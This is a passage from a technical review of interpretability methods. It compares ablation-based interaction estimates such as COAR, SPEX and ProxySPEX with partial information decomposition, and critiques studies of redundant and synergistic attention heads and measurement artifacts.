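A test is monotonic if adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Ordinary faithfulness tests aren't monotonic. In the example, the circuit containing only x passes, but adding ReLU(x) makes it fail.

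Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee over inputs and patches is monotonic under two conditions. The region used for patching must contain the region of inputs, and any activations that two groups of components can take on separate inputs must also be possible together on one input. A component added to a passing circuit then takes its natural value, which was already one of the patches in the earlier test. This adds no new cases, so the larger circuit still passes. The second condition is hard to meet because components in a real network tend to vary together.

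The search for the smallest circuit in the whole model uses blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal breaks the model. With a monotonic test, every working circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is the smallest working circuit. Two redundant components form a blocking pair even though neither blocks alone, so this search takes redundancy into account. Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three neurons in a 31-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits, which has 4,991 possible sets of that size. Larger blocking sets may exist, so the result is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, though in some runs the bound was exact.

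The next table compares circuits from ordinary sampling with circuits that have the guarantee over inputs. Each circuit had to match the model on three images.

| Network's task | Components | Size, sampled | Size, proved | Sampled circuits that pass the proof | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |
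| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, most of which fail the test. But the guarantee covers only small changes to three images, and a wider guarantee can require almost the whole network. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of the digits change by up to 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

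The digit network has 10,479 parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as GPT-2 small. Even at this size, a few per cent of the robustness checks timed out, and verification is itself NP-hard for networks like these. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. For language models, researchers use shortcuts that need fewer runs but assume more about how components combine and don't provide such guarantees.

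### Assume that effects nearly add up

The simplest shortcut is to ablate many random sets of components and fit a linear regression to the resulting scores. Each component gets one coefficient, and the predicted effect of a joint ablation is the sum of the ablated components' coefficients. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) did this in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* with a method called COAR. For a ResNet-50 image classifier with 22,720 filters, which form 258 million pairs, they used 100,000 random sets, each containing 5% of the filters.

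They then predicted the effects of new random sets of the same size. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured scores, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single-filter ablations. They also applied the method to the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

Both kinds of prediction are sums, so neither models interactions. Regression predicts better partly because each coefficient averages a component's effect over models in which some other components are already ablated. Suppose each component is ablated with probability α. In the OR model, ablating A matters only if B is already ablated, so A's coefficient is α. In the AND model, it is 1 − α. At α = 0.05, a redundant component therefore gets a coefficient of 0.05, more than the zero from a single ablation but far below its Shapley value of 0.5. At α = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.5 in both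 models and no longer distinguishes them.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is the wrong form for a network with strong nonlinear interactions, but argue that it predicts well enough to be useful. They used its coefficients to pick eight filters. Ablating these together cut accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. But a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to only about 42% of the variance. The rest is some mixture of interactions and estimation error, and the regression does not identify which components interact.

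### Assume few interactions, mostly small

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, allow for interactions but assume that only a few matter and that each involves only a few components. They write the score as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each set T:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T), summed over all sets T

S is the set of intact components. The sign of each term depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of T's members, and the coefficient F(T) gives its size. The pair's coefficient is −1/4 in the OR model and +1/4 in the AND model. A pair's Banzhaf interaction index is four times its coefficient.

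The Möbius transform described earlier contains the same information, but it is sensitive to noise. The Möbius term for five components adds and subtracts 32 measured scores, so their errors accumulate. A Fourier coefficient averages all the scores, so random errors largely cancel.

Estimating every coefficient separately would still take too many ablations, so SPEX uses ablation patterns that mix the coefficients in a known way. It generates one pattern from each of the 256 possible strings of eight bits. Each component has its own random selection of the bits, and the parity of those bits determines whether the component is left intact. Transforming the 256 scores gives 256 sums of coefficients, and every coefficient of the full model appears in exactly one sum. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.

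SPEX then finds which set T that coefficient belongs to by repeating the 256 runs with a chosen group of components flipped, so that intact ones become ablated and ablated ones become intact. The sum changes sign if T contains an odd number of the flipped components and keeps its sign otherwise. After enough different flips, the pattern of signs identifies T. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify T when noise has reversed a few signs.

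SPEX does this with three separate families of patterns. Two large coefficients that fall into the same sum in one family usually fall into different sums in another. Once the algorithm has identified a coefficient, it can subtract that coefficient from the other sums that contain it, which often reveals more coefficients.

For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, Butler and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 runs are needed, although there are 79 million sets of five or fewer features. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, reaching roughly 38,000 for 1,000 features.

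SPEX was tested on parts of the input, such as words and sentences, not on model components. On one question with 128 sentences of background text, the most important triple SPEX found was the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

Another test checked a joint effect directly. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. SPEX found a four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

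SPEX fails if many coefficients matter, because large ones then share the same sums and the algorithm can't separate them. It can also do badly with too few runs. On three of the four datasets that Butler and colleagues used, they allowed too few runs for SPEX to identify influential features better than a linear regression did.

### Assume that large interactions contain smaller ones

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of ablations by about a factor of ten with ProxySPEX, which also assumes that when an interaction between three components is large, some of the pairs and single components within it have large coefficients too.

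They checked this on movie reviews and captioned images, using functions that SPEX had already recovered well. For each large coefficient, they removed one member of its set at a time and looked up the coefficient of the smaller set. On average, more than 80% of these smaller sets also had large coefficients. The check again covered parts of the input rather than attention heads, so it doesn't show that heads follow the same pattern.

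ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets in which each component has an even chance of being intact, and measure the score for each.
2. Fit gradient boosted trees to these scores.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, and adjust them to the measured scores if this improves predictions on held-out data.

A decision tree predicts the score by checking one component at a time, such as whether head A is intact and then whether head B is. Each check after the first applies in only one branch, so a tree can represent interactions. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

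The third step is exact and needs no further runs of the model. At a point where the tree asks about component i, let L and R be the Fourier coefficients of the two branches, with i ablated in L and intact in R. The coefficients of the whole are then

F(T) = (L(T) + R(T)) / 2

F(T with i) = (L(T) − R(T)) / 2

for any set T that doesn't contain i. Applying the rule from the ends of the branches upwards gives the coefficients of the whole tree, and adding up the trees gives the coefficients of the fitted function. In the text and image tests, about 200 coefficients predicted the scores as well as the full list.

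Trees suit this assumption because they are fitted greedily. The algorithm first splits on the component that most improves the prediction by itself, then looks within each branch for a second component that helps. It therefore tends to find a large interaction by first finding the smaller ones it contains.

For the same reason, it fails on pure parity. In the earlier example with three bits, no component has an effect by itself, so no first split is better than any other. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation. The trees performed poorly on a function made up of ten random interactions of five features each, with no smaller terms. That function has only ten nonzero coefficients, so it satisfies SPEX's sparsity assumption. A linear regression can't detect these interactions, because every single-component coefficient is zero.

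### Pruning attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on American history from the MMLU benchmark. They took three groups of 96 heads: those in the first three layers, three middle layers and the last three layers. For each group, they ablated 5,000 random subsets and measured accuracy on 120 of the questions, which took about two and a half hours.

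They then used the fitted function to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. One comparison method was LASSO, a linear regression that assumes additivity and sets small coefficients to zero. The other drew 5,000 random sets of heads of the required size and kept the set with the highest accuracy on the first 120 questions. ProxySPEX gave higher test accuracy than both in every layer group and at every level of pruning.

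Butler and colleagues' conference poster marks these gains in accuracy and also divides the energy of the fitted function, which is the sum of its squared coefficients:

| Layers | Gain, 50% of heads kept | Gain, 66% kept | Gain, 83% kept | Single heads | Pairs and larger sets within a layer | Pairs and larger sets across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | +11% | +2% | +4% | 80% | 8% | 12% |
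| 14–16 | +6% | +1% | +5% | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | +1% | +3% | +3% | 51% | 39% | 10% |

The labels on the poster don't specify what the gains are measured against. Five of the nine gains are also small, amounting to about three questions or fewer, since each of the 111 test questions counts for 0.9 percentage points. The gain of 11% in the first layers is harder to attribute to chance. But interactions have their smallest share of the energy in those layers, so the size of the benefit doesn't follow the amount of interaction.

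The energy shares show a clearer trend. The share from single heads falls from four fifths in the first layers to half in the last, and interactions within layers account for nearly all of the change. In the last layers, interactions within a layer have almost four times as much energy as those across layers, although the 96 heads form 1,488 pairs within layers and 3,072 across them.

Heads in the same layer can't feed into each other, so serial dependence between them can't explain these interactions. Squaring the coefficients removes their signs, so the shares don't show whether the heads replace each other or need each other.

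The ablation method may contribute to the result. When Butler and colleagues set some of a layer's heads to zero, they scaled up the rest to compensate. If half the heads are removed, for example, the others are scaled by a factor of two. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many others in its layer are intact, an interaction added by the experiment. This interaction would have to matter more in the last layers to explain the trend, and repeating the experiment without the scaling would show whether it does.

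The random subsets also remove about half of the 96 heads on average, so the shares describe a heavily pruned part of the model. The experiment does not measure interactions between the three groups or with the other 23 layers. Accuracy is also a coarse score, and results from one model, one school subject and one score are narrow evidence about attention heads in general.

The experiment also saved few runs compared with measuring pairs directly. Ninety-six heads form 4,560 pairs, so 5,000 runs would have been enough to ablate every head and every pair in the otherwise intact model. However, the random subsets also contain information about interactions among more than two heads, and the saving grows with the number of components. Sampling at the same rate for all 1,024 heads would take about 82,000 runs, compared with 523,776 for the pairs.

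### Large redundant groups

Redundancy in large groups is difficult for all three shortcuts. If any one of several components is enough, a run shows their importance only when it removes them all. The next table gives the expected number of runs that remove every component in one group.

| Size of group | 5,000 runs, half of the components removed | 100,000 runs, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,250 | 250 |
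| 3 | 625 | 12 |
| 4 | 312 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 78 | 0.002 |
| 12 | 1 | practically 0 |

At the 5% rate that Shah and colleagues used for ResNet-50, the regression data would almost never include the effect of removing a group of four components together. Removing half of the components makes the effects of larger groups detectable, but only in a badly damaged model.

Such a group is also a bad fit for SPEX. An ideal OR of six components has 63 Fourier coefficients besides the constant, all of size 1/64, so a small number of them can't describe it. The same group is a single term in the decomposition of ablation damage. Whether a model has few interactions therefore depends partly on how the experimenter writes the score.

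Checking a suspected group of neurons takes far fewer runs than finding one. Shilov and colleagues tested every combination of the six vowel neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with 64 runs, but the model's neurons form more than 10³¹ possible groups of six.

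## What does information decomposition add to ablation?

Information decomposition calculates how much information several components carry, separately and together, about a target such as the model's answer. It does this without ablations, using the intact model's activations across many inputs. The results include a "redundant" part and a "synergistic" part, but both measure information that the components carry, which the rest of the model may not use.

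### Dividing information into four parts

The entropy H(Y) measures the uncertainty about a variable Y, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between Y and a source A is the amount by which knowing A reduces that uncertainty:

I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y given A)

The mutual information between A and Y is one bit if Y is a fair bit and A is a copy of it, and zero if A and Y are independent.

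The amounts of information that two sources carry about a target don't always add up. If Y is a fair bit and A and B are both copies of it, each carries one bit about Y, but together they still carry only one. Now suppose A and B are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither source alone carries any information about Y, but together they determine it.

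Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divide the joint information into a redundant part R that either source provides, a unique part for each source, and a synergistic part S that only the two together provide:

I(Y; A, B) = R + U_A + U_B + S

I(Y; A) = R + U_A

I(Y; B) = R + U_B

In partial information decomposition, the two copies have one redundant bit, the exclusive-or has one synergistic bit, and all the other parts are zero.

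The three equations contain four unknowns, so they don't determine the parts. They do fix the difference R − S, which neuroscientists had long used as a measure of redundancy or synergy. Williams and Beer show that this difference can be misleading. In one of their examples, it is zero even though the two sources have half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy. With three sources, the usual generalisation gives the same value to three copies of a bit, which are purely redundant, and to three-bit parity, which is purely synergistic.

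### Why there is no agreed measure of redundancy

Separating R from S requires one more definition. For each value of Y, Williams and Beer take the smaller of the amounts of information that A and B provide about that value, then average the results. With this measure, called I_min, no part of the decomposition is negative.

But I_min gives a strange answer when A and B are independent fair bits and Y is the pair (A, B). Each source reveals its own half of Y, so each should have one bit of unique information. I_min compares only the amount of information each source gives about Y. Both amounts are one bit, so it reports one bit of redundancy. The equations then leave no unique information and one bit of synergy.

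Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from a decision problem instead. Suppose one person sees A, another sees B, and both choose actions whose rewards depend on Y. A has unique information if there is some set of rewards for which the person who sees A can expect to do better. This depends on how A relates to Y and how B relates to Y, but not on how A and B relate to each other. They therefore consider every joint distribution Q that preserves the first two relationships, and define

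U_A = minimum over Q of I_Q(Y; A given B)

A's unique information is the least that A could add for someone who already knows B. The equations then give the other three parts. When the target is the pair (A, B), only one distribution is possible, and each source has one unique bit. When the target is the exclusive-or, one possible distribution, Q, makes all three variables independent, so neither source has unique information and the whole bit is synergy.

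Other definitions remain in use because the basic axioms don't single one out, as *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains, and because the intuitive extra requirements conflict with each other. One of these requirements, the identity axiom, sets the redundancy of A and B about the pair (A, B) equal to their mutual information, which rules out the strange answer above. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that for three sources this axiom is incompatible with keeping every part non-negative in Williams and Beer's framework.

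*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that a decomposition similarly cannot combine non-negative parts, a chain rule for the target, and invariance to how the variables are encoded. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves that, with three or more sources, non-negative parts also conflict with a chain rule for sources. Under this rule, if A and B are each paired with a third source, C, the redundancy between the two pairs must equal the information C gives about the target plus the average redundancy of A and B once C is known. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, accept that no measure is best for every purpose and advise choosing one to suit the data and the problem.

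The number of parts is another obstacle. With three sources, some information may be available either from the first source alone or from the second and third together, which is a mixture of redundancy and synergy. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) shows that the number of parts is always two less than a Dedekind number, a sequence from combinatorics that grows extremely fast. The ordinary interaction terms, one for each non-empty set of components, are few by comparison:

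| Sources | Interaction terms | Information parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 166 |
| 5 | 31 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 63 | 7,828,352 |

Eight sources already have more than 5 × 10²² parts. Most applications therefore decompose only pairs.

### Carrying information and using it

Two heads can be informationally redundant without being causally redundant. Suppose both carry the bit that determines the answer, but later layers read only the first head. The decomposition gives one redundant bit, because either head's activation predicts the answer. Ablating the first head destroys the behaviour, but ablating the second has no effect whether or not the first is intact, so the ablation interaction is zero.

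Conversely, information decomposition can miss a backup. The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof has the same activation on every input until the name movers are removed, so it carries no information in the intact model. A decomposition of the intact model's activations would give it zero, even though it is a perfect replacement for the name movers.

The OR, AND and sum models show how far apart the two kinds of redundancy can be. Suppose first that A and B always match, both clean on half the inputs and both corrupted on the other half. All three models then score 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Their data are identical, so no calculation on those data can distinguish them. Now suppose that an experimenter patches A and B independently, each with an even chance of being clean. The last two columns use Bertschinger and colleagues' definition:

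| Model | Ablation interaction | Redundant bits, A and B match | Redundant bits, A and B independent | Synergistic bits, A and B independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | +1 | 1 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| AND | −1 | 1 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Bertschinger and colleagues calculate the decomposition values for AND. OR has the same values because it is AND with the zeros and ones swapped, and swapping labels doesn't change the amount of information. So even with random patching, the decomposition gives the same result for an AND model and an OR model, although their ablation interactions have opposite signs.

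The sum has the most synergy, although the effects of its inputs add exactly. The total remains uncertain until both inputs are known. Informational synergy therefore doesn't imply an interaction in the patching sense.

Some studies combine the decomposition with interventions on the input. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, use the image and the text as the two sources and the model's choice among several answers as the target. They estimate what a model would predict from the text alone by replacing the image's internal representation with noise, and replace the text's representation to estimate what it would predict from the image alone. Across 26 models and four datasets, redundancy and information unique to the image were consistently small. Synergy had a larger share on two of the datasets, a general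 test of visual reasoning and a test of hallucination. The decomposition describes how these models use the two inputs but doesn't show which components combine them.

### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Early work applied the decomposition to much smaller neural networks. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan applied it to generative networks in 2017, and *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) used it to describe how information is spread across the neurons in a network's layers. Some of this work suggested that representations shift from redundancy towards synergy during training.

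Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, apply the approach to language models, following a study that had found a highly synergistic set of regions in the human brain. They ran 60 prompts through models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. The prompts, such as "Correct the error: He go to school every day," covered six kinds of task, from grammar to social understanding. For each of 100 generated tokens, they recorded the norm (vector length) of every attention head's output, which gave each head a series of 100 numbers per prompt. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, they recorded experts instead of heads.

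Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then analysed every pair of heads with integrated information decomposition, which extends the method to changes over time. The sources are the two heads' norms at one token, and the targets are the same two norms at the next token. Information of each of the four kinds can stay the same kind or become another at the next token, which gives 16 terms. For example, information that only one head carries at first may be in both heads a token later. They used two of the terms: synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy.

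For each head, they averaged synergy and redundancy over all its pairs, ranked the heads by each average, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In every model family, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were mostly redundant.

To find out whether this pattern comes from training or the architecture, they measured it in saved versions of Pythia-1B from different stages of training. It was absent at the start and appeared gradually. The architecture was the same throughout, so the pattern must depend on what the model learned.

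Three further experiments tested whether the synergistic heads matter:

| Experiment | Components changed | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation in order of rank | Most synergistic first | Random order, five runs | Larger change in next-token probabilities |
| Noise added to weights | Most synergistic 25% | Random heads and the most redundant heads | Largest drop in accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems; smallest drop for the redundant heads |
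| Fine-tuning | Most synergistic 50% | Random half and most redundant half | Highest MATH accuracy with reinforcement learning; no significant difference with supervised training |

The ablation experiment measured the change by KL divergence and fed the ablated model the tokens that the intact model had generated, so early differences couldn't accumulate. The fine-tuning experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs for each choice of heads. Under reinforcement learning, the synergistic half beat the random half by about 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by about 5. These gaps are relative to the variation between runs, so a gap of 5 standard deviations could still be modest in percentage points.

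Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that synergy supports generalisation, and that reinforcement learning encourages generalisation while supervised training encourages memorisation. But the contrast between the methods could partly reflect the data, because reinforcement learning used MATH's own training problems and supervised training used a separate collection, OpenMathInstruct-2.

### Synergy or layer position?

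The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, and the redundant heads are mostly in the early and late layers. A random set is spread over the whole model. All three experiments therefore also compare middle layers with other layers, and middle layers may matter more to mathematical reasoning for reasons unrelated to synergy. Ablating heads in order of rank also concentrates the ablations in a few layers, which may impair the model more than spreading the same number across many layers.

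A better control would draw random heads from the same layers, with the same number from each. Another would compare the most and least synergistic heads within a single layer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues report neither. The Pythia result doesn't replace either control, because training gives middle layers many other properties at the same time.

The small effect of disturbing the redundant heads is also hard to interpret. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues expected it because redundancy makes a system robust, but redundancy protects a system only while some copies remain. If the most redundant quarter of the heads were copies of each other that the model needed, disturbing them together should have been very harmful. Either enough copies remained outside the group, or those heads contributed little to MATH. Measuring the effect of disturbing each head alone, as well as the whole group,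 would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Is a norm enough?

A head's output is a vector, and its direction determines what the head promotes. A name mover can write "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another with vectors of the same length, so the norm doesn't show which name it wrote. Two heads may also have similar norms because both respond strongly to punctuation, even though they write entirely different things. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification and can't capture all of a head's information.

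They also measure the norm before the output matrix, which converts the head's result into what it adds to the residual stream. A vector with a large norm before this step may therefore add little to the stream. The targets are the heads' own norms at the next token, so the synergy score measures how well two norms predict their own next values and doesn't take the model's answer into account.

The choice of redundancy measure raises a further doubt. According to the methods section, the study used I_min, but Riedl and Rosas describe it as using the smaller of the two sources' mutual informations with the target. (Rosas is an author of both papers.) Both measures have the same problem with the pair (A, B). Suppose two heads ignore each other, and each carries one fair bit of its own from one token to the next. Their joint future is then such a pair. An ordinary decomposition with either measure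 gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit, although the heads neither share nor integrate any information.

The integrated version splits these amounts further, so its scores may differ. Still, some of the apparent synergy could come from heads that are independent of each other and predictable from their own past. Running the same analysis on artificial, unconnected series with the same predictability would show how much of it does.

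### Mutual information as an interaction score

*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) applies the Möbius transform, the exact decomposition behind the interaction indices, to information instead of ablation effects. For each example, the method records which token each head attends to most and treats the resulting sequence of positions as the head's symbol. The value of a set of heads is based on the joint entropy of their symbols. A pair's term is the mutual information between the two heads, so it is never negative. Bouchaffra tested heads within the same layer of BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 maths problems. Every triple term was negative, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among three heads.

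The model's output doesn't enter these terms either. They show only how similarly the heads attend.

The estimates also look saturated. In BERT, nearly every pair of heads in the first layer scores about 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest entropy possible with 500 samples. Entropy reaches this maximum when every example produces a different symbol. Each head's symbol then identifies the example, and therefore the other head's symbol, so any two heads appear to share all their information even if they are unrelated.

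The same problem would explain the negative triples. In GPT-2's first layer, head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, and the lowest pair scores are about 5.4. If heads 0 and 2 are both saturated, the term for heads 0, 1 and 2 must equal minus head 1's entropy, whatever the heads compute. The reported value is −5.403. Finding out whether the heads are redundant would require many more examples or a coarser symbol.

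Bouchaffra also used the terms to prune GPT-2, scoring each head by its own entropy plus half of its mutual information with every other head in the layer. This score resembles a Shapley value, but if entropy is the value being divided, the mutual information should be subtracted, because the joint entropy of two similar heads is less than the sum of their separate entropies. Adding it makes heads that resemble many others less likely to be pruned. When the other heads are saturated, the score ranks heads only by how varied their attention is.

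The ranking still worked better than random selection for heavier pruning. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. When less than about 12% of heads were removed, random pruning was sometimes better. The result suggests that heads with very predictable attention are often safe to remove, a finding that doesn't depend on any interaction between heads.

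### Information decomposition as a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" too loosely, for everything from interacting heads to teams of agents. They propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome. This criterion would make such claims comparable across different kinds of system, and would at least require researchers to name the parts and the outcome.

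One of their practical tests needs only a summary V of the whole system, such as a group's total error. It subtracts what each part X_k reveals about the next value of V from what V reveals about it:

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X_k now; V next)

A positive result indicates synergy among some number of parts. The test avoids computing the enormous number of terms in a full decomposition, but redundancy can hide the synergy. If ten parts are copies of the bit that determines V, the result is 1 − 10 = −9, and the system would need more than nine bits of synergy to make the result positive.

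The criterion is a weak necessary condition. The sum model meets it with a full bit of synergy when its inputs vary independently, even though their effects are exactly additive. Meeting the criterion therefore doesn't show that a whole is more than the sum of its parts in the sense that ablation measures.

Riedl and Rosas recognise that theory doesn't determine which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use, and that the synergistic-core study covers only pairs. They also list detecting synergy and identifying its causes as separate levels of evidence. Yet they describe the core as causally necessary for tasks that require integration. The comparisons with random and redundant heads don't establish this. Ablating pairs of heads from the same layer, some with high synergy scores and some with high redundancy scores, would show whether either score predicts the ablation interaction.

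## When does the experiment itself create the interaction?

An interaction is a difference between measured scores, so how an experimenter measures them can produce an interaction even when neither component backs up or depends on the other.

### Logits or probabilities

Suppose two components each add 2 to the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer, and the rest of the model contributes nothing to it. The logit difference is 4 with both components, 2 with one and 0 with neither, so the effects are additive. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50 in the three cases. Removing one component lowers this probability by 0.10, and removing both lowers it by 0.48, about 2.4 times the sum of the two individual drops. Measured by probability, the components appear redundant.

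The sign of the interaction can also depend on the rest of the model. In the next table, the two components are unchanged, but the rest of the model favours the wrong answer by 1 or 3 logits.

| Logits in favour of the wrong answer | Logit difference with both, one, neither | Interaction in logit difference | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-probability | Interaction in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
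| 1 | 3, 1, −1 | 0 | +0.24 | +0.74 | +1 |
| 3 | 1, −1, −3 | 0 | −0.24 | +0.74 | −1 |

Accuracy turns the same additive pair into a perfect OR in the first row and a perfect AND in the second.

A claim that one component can replace another is a claim about mechanism. The logit difference is usually the best scale for testing it, because components can add fixed amounts to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda concede that this reasoning fails when a component's output depends on the logit difference it reads. They recommend calculating several scores and trusting the logit difference most when the scores disagree. But someone who wants to know how much more often a model will give a harmful answer after two deletions needs to measure the interaction in probability.

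Complete redundancy doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If removing either component alone leaves the score on a prompt unchanged and removing both lowers it, the same is true on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. Partial redundancy does depend on the scale, because whenever each single removal lowers the score and removing both lowers it further, some order-preserving change of scale makes the two effects additive. A claim of partial redundancy therefore needs a reason for preferring its scale.

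### Normalisation can look like backup

Even the logit difference isn't quite linear, because the final normalisation layer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the stream contains a background of length 1 that has no effect on the answer, and A and B each add 1 at right angles to it, in the direction of the right answer. If x is their total contribution, the score after normalisation is

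x / √(1 + x²)

This gives 0.894 with both components, 0.707 with one and 0 with neither. Removing one lowers the value by 0.187, while removing both lowers it by 0.894, again about 2.4 times the sum of the two individual drops. B writes the same vector whether or not A is present, but removing A shortens the stream, so the division leaves B's contribution at 0.707 instead of 0.447. The effect is small when the components make up little of the stream. If A and B each add 0.1, the drop from removing both exceeds the sum of the individual drops by only 1.5%.

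Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a general formula for ablating a component that only the final normalisation can respond to:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's direct effect

S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and the direct effect is what the component contributes directly to the token's logit. If the ablation shortens the residual stream vector, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term amplifies the existing score. A ratio of 1.02 would add 0.3 to a logit of 15, but only 0.07 to GPT-2 small's average IOI logit difference of 3.56.

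Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, 99% when they used averages and 100% when they used zeros. As a rough indication, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect across many layers of several models. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, which turns negative values into zeros and can raise the average.

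Other experiments found a smaller role for rescaling. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong and colleagues) repeated its IOI measurements with every normalisation factor held at its value in the intact model. The eight documented backup heads kept 81% of their growth, so rescaling accounts for about a fifth of it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four chat models judge whether a statement is true. When the researchers disturbed one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked in later parts of the model. These estimates may not conflict, because replacing a whole head's output with an unrelated one tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, while exchanging a neuron's value for the one it takes on a matching false statement doesn't necessarily do so.

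Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced GPT-2's varying normalisation factors with constants, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. In the original GPT-2 small, estimates of heads' direct effects that treat the final factor as fixed were wrong by 49% of the average effect. In the altered model the error was zero because the readout is linear. However, attribution patching did not become significantly more accurate, which suggests that most of its error comes from other nonlinearities. Repeating joint ablations in these models would show which interactions survive without normalisation, although fine-tuning may also have changed the circuits.

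Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation factors during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation. An interaction that disappears when the factors are frozen still affects anyone who deletes both components, because the deployed model does rescale its residual stream. But it isn't evidence that one component responds to the loss of the other.

### The replacement value

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear case where the replacement value determines the result. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options. For each question, Yavuz chose the 12 MLP neurons that had the largest effect when set to zero, then measured all 4,096 subsets of them. The score was the logit difference between the right and wrong letters.

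Zeroing all 12 neurons cut this margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects were almost perfectly additive. The sum of single effects explained 99% of the variation between subsets, and no pair had an interaction above the threshold. The pattern also carried over to rephrased questions. On ten new questions, zeroing a group of neurons fixed in advance cut the margin by 24%.

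Yavuz then replaced the same neurons' activations with other values:

| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Median change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons' activations hardly vary between questions. Their typical size was 2.53, but their typical difference from their average on other questions was only 0.12. Zeroing a neuron therefore changes its activation about 20 times as much as changing the question does. This removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and nothing suggests that the signal contains information about Paris or Stockholm.

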